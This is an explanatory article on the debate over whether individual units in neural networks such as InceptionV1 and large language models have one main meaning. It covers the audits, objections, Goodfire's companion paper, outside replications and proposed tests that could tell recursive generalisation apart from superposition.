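Training could produce such a chain in small steps. A unit that responds to "iy" already responds to "diy". The words after "diy" are often about repairs and crafts, so later layers may begin to use the unit to predict such words. The same words also follow "do it yourself", and gradient descent will strengthen the unit's response to that phrase if doing so lowers the loss. Someone who sees only the finished unit would find that it responds to "iy" and to a phrase that doesn't contain those letters together, but wouldn't see the steps that connect them.

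Cammarata traces the idea to a subsection of the 2021 CLIP study he co-wrote, which suggested that the links between Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip might be left over from an early stage of training. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and tracked the units he found hardest to interpret, he saw them begin to respond to neighbouring subjects.

Cammarata describes superposition as a knot that the network could have tied in many almost equally good ways, so you can learn almost nothing about one thing from the others that share its unit. The two explanations differ on this point, which is why they lead to the different predictions about training in the table.

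| | Recursive generalisation | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Things that share a unit | Resemble each other, directly or through intermediate steps | Rarely occur together, and need not resemble each other |
| During training | Each new subject resembles one that the unit already detects | New subjects can be unrelated to the old ones |
| Retraining from new random weights | The same groupings tend to return | The groupings mostly change |
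| With fewer units | Broader concepts | More unrelated subjects per unit |
| Use by later layers | Use what the subjects have in common | Combine several units to tell the subjects apart |

Both mechanisms could operate in one network. Cats and cars also rarely appear together in ImageNet photographs, so a unit that responds to both is consistent with either mechanism.

Recursive generalisation is also a looser idea than a shared shape. Every picture either has a V shape or lacks one, but a chain only requires each subject to resemble another in the chain, and with enough intermediate steps a person can connect almost any two things. A claim of recursive generalisation is therefore convincing only where researchers have watched the steps occur in order during training, as Cammarata says he has.

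Some apparent mixtures have a much simpler explanation. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a unit in a large language model that mostly responded to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. He thought he had found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both were related to "pr". Anyone could check the Base64 part with new examples. Base64 turns "pro" into cHJv and "pre" into cHJl, so the unit should respond to other encoded words that begin with "pr" and not to encoded words that begin with other letters.

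### What the audits counted

Cammarata bases his claims about language models on two audits. Hindustan Times reports that he used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL and judged about 70 per cent of them to have one main meaning. Allowing only for sampling error, the range for all 307,200 units is 66 to 74 per cent.

The other audit, which Cammarata calls preliminary, covered Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model. He estimates that about 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

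A pole is the positive or the negative side of a unit. Units in recent language models have two sides because of how they compute an activation, which is usually

a = SiLU(g) × u,

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the residual stream. SiLU(g) is close to g for large positive values and close to 0 for large negative ones. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u is −2 instead, it is about −5.7. The unit adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts what a positive one would add. Different texts can cause the two signs.

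Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting whole units would. If 90 per cent of poles respond to only one thing, and the two poles of a unit are independent, both poles do so in only 81 per cent of units. Even those units may respond to two things, one at each pole. Treating the poles separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects on the model, but the result is not the share of units that respond to only one thing.

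The figure also depends on which activations count. A unit for Donald Trump responds weakly to people related to him, and a unit for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards these weak responses as extensions of a single function. He also says that one of his tools wrongly assigned the *Titanic* unit an unrelated function, because the tool used only the text before each token and the unit was often active when "boat" came next. When he examined some small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the units were not arbitrary mixtures.

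News coverage compared these figures with the 1.7 per cent of units that Cammarata's OpenAI project could interpret in 2023. thezvi points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The later figure comes from a different model and is a percentage of poles instead of units.

The GPT-2 XL audit covers the same units as the 2023 project, which removes those two differences, but it used a different test. In 2023, a unit passed if GPT-4 could predict its activations accurately enough from a short description. The new audit checked whether a unit has one main meaning. A unit like the supposed detector for days of the week, which missed a sentence about Thursday, could have one main meaning and still be hard to predict. (The 1.7 per cent is higher than the 0.3 per cent given earlier because it comes from what Cammarata calls the 2023 project's most generous measure.)

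Better tools also account for some of the change, since GPT-4's limits lowered the 2023 scores. Scoring the 2026 descriptions with the 2023 procedure, on the same 500 units, would show how much really changed.

### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, the head of interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he also thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

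In a footnote to his essay, Cammarata accepts that the figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as "one thing", and says he kept a number only because early readers felt lost without one. He thinks the exact share matters little and the important question is why things share a unit at all. This answers the complaint about the 90 per cent, but it doesn't fully answer the one about looseness, because deciding whether a grouping is related or arbitrary requires the same kind of judgement.

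Nanda also doubts that explaining much of what a unit does guarantees a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates the worry with a unit for pointed objects that has a quite different role when a unit for socks is also active. HeadTopics reports the related objection that researchers need to explain how units connect into circuits as well as what each one detects. In the extracts that thezvi quotes, Cammarata expects the problem to become easier as work proceeds because, as in a crossword, each unit that researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing. But he calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what the field needs.

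thezvi quotes a reader who saw people at OpenAI outside interpretability celebrating the essay, while interpretability researchers mostly called it fine. Even a favourable response, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, allowed that Cammarata might be wrong, or might have misinterpreted correct findings.

### The technical paper and the first checks

Goodfire published the essay's promised technical companion on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of units, called experts. The paper extends the essay's case but is not an independent check of it, because Cammarata is one of the five authors.

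The researchers first tested whether weak activations matter by keeping only the strongest 7.8 per cent of each token's activations in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If that is typical, a faint response to an unrelated subject will usually have little effect, which supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations.

They then grouped each unit's activations into "modes" according to which earlier components caused them and how later ones used them. Most units had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the unit's effect. Units with more than one mode had only a few. One unit for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", and Colorado has tornadoes, but such links are easy to find afterwards and don't show why the two share a unit.

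AI agents also ran experiments on units and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways.

1. A second model used the description to judge whether a passage activated the unit. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
2. A model predicted the unit's activations token by token, and the team used these predictions in place of the real values. Where activations were high, this undid 73 per cent of the damage from switching the unit off, as a share of the most that the procedure could have restored.
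3. Agents wrote new text intended to activate the unit, and it did so more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest, because a random passage seldom comes close to matching the description. A judge that believed a unit responded to all days of the week would rarely see a sentence about Thursday that could test this belief. The second is much harder to pass with a vague description, since it requires predictions good enough for the model to use. The third is roughly the text equivalent of the optimised image and has the same limitation, since two units can respond most strongly to the same input but differ on all others.

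Tigges and colleagues' claims are more cautious than the essay's title. They state that some units are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a unit is called monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. They therefore study a unit's role in the network before the similarity of its inputs.

The first outside check of the result about weak activations was *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). It measured how many units each of 23 open models must keep at each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Fully explaining a single prediction would therefore mean explaining more units in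 the larger model, even if each one were clearer.

The 7.8 per cent figure also excludes a group of units in Goodfire's model that processes every token. With those included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active units under Goodfire's rule, or 12 per cent if one ranks them all together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, units looked unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. A unit that receives only similar tokens has little chance to respond to unrelated ones. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated that check on Goodfire's model. It has also promised a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim but has not yet published it.

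Shone and Dunlap (2026) approached the question from the output side in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They used the Jacobian lens to translate into words what each unit adds to a language model's residual stream. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit adds "John", which begins both answers.

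That example shows another way unrelated inputs can share a unit. The program John the Ripper and the Gospel have no subject in common, and no chain of resemblances is needed to link them, because the model uses both in the same way. But a low share of mixed outputs does not imply a low share of mixed inputs. A unit always adds the same list of numbers, apart from its sign and size, so a unit that responded to ten unrelated subjects could still pass this test.

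Researchers had begun returning to single units before Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP units of language models describe the models' computations as sparsely as the directions of a sparse autoencoder do. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that chosen units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results support using units as a starting point, but they all concern language models and don't test the V shape in InceptionV1.

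### A test that could separate the explanations

The V shape came from looking at images already known to activate the unit, and it is easy to find a theme that way. If an observer considers 50 possible themes, such as shapes, colours and textures, and each has a 5 per cent chance of fitting the images by accident, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. An accidental theme should fail on new images, so a fair test would fix both descriptions first and then choose new images on which they disagree.

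| New picture | Shape only | Cat or car, with no shared shape | Shape with cat and car details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face with a V-shaped outline | High | High | High |
| Cat's face with a rounded outline | Low | High | Low to medium |
| V-shaped object with no cat or car | High | Low | Medium to high |
| Round object | Low | Low | Low |

Whether a shared shape explains the unit depends on the two middle rows. The pool table belongs in the third row, but one object is not enough. The test needs dozens of V shapes, selected without regard to their activations and shown at several angles and sizes, including plain drawings, folded napkins and open scissors. It also needs cats and cars with edited outlines but unchanged whiskers and chrome. Cammarata and colleagues tested the curve detectors with drawings in much the same way in 2020.

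The audits need a different control: a set of units whose subjects are unrelated. Researchers can make these by combining the images or texts that most strongly activate two randomly chosen units, then mixing these artificial cases with real ones so that raters can't tell which is which. Random photographs or sentences would be too easy a control, because in the study of BERT, people found patterns far more often in sentences selected by a random direction than in sentences chosen at random.

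The control matters because it gives the rate of false positives. If s is the true share of units with one job, t the share of those that raters recognise as such, and f the share of artificial mixtures that they wrongly accept, then

reported share = t × s + f × (1 − s).

Suppose the reported share is 90 per cent and t is 95 per cent. If raters accept half of the artificial mixtures, s is 89 per cent and the audit was nearly right, but if they accept 85 per cent, s is only 50 per cent. Measuring f would also settle much of the argument with Nanda about whether the definition is too loose.

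Switching off channels in the previous layer can show whether cats and cars activate 4e:55 by the same route. In the earlier example, a V contributes 6 of the 8 points for both subjects, so switching off the channels that detect the V should lower the score for both to 2. In a true mixture, switching off the channels for whiskers and fur would lower the score for cats a lot and leave cars at 8. A sparse autoencoder would be less decisive. Gorton used one to separate mixed units elsewhere in InceptionV1, but it might also split a V-shape unit with cat and car branches into a cat direction and a car direction.

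Switching off 4e:55 would test whether the network uses it as a shape detector. If the V shape matters to the network, accuracy should fall on ImageNet's pool table and bullet train classes as well as on cats and cars. If accuracy didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, since other units might detect the same shape.

Retraining could test the broader claim about why things share units. Suppose superposition were equally likely to pair cats with any of 50 subjects that seldom appear beside them. The chance of a cat-and-car pair would then be 2 per cent in any one network, and less than 1 in 1,000 in at least three networks out of ten. If cats and cars repeatedly shared a unit, something about them must be causing it. Copies of the network saved during training would show how the pairing develops. If the unit first detected a shape and only later came to respond to cats and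 cars, drawings of a V should activate it before whiskers or chrome have any effect.
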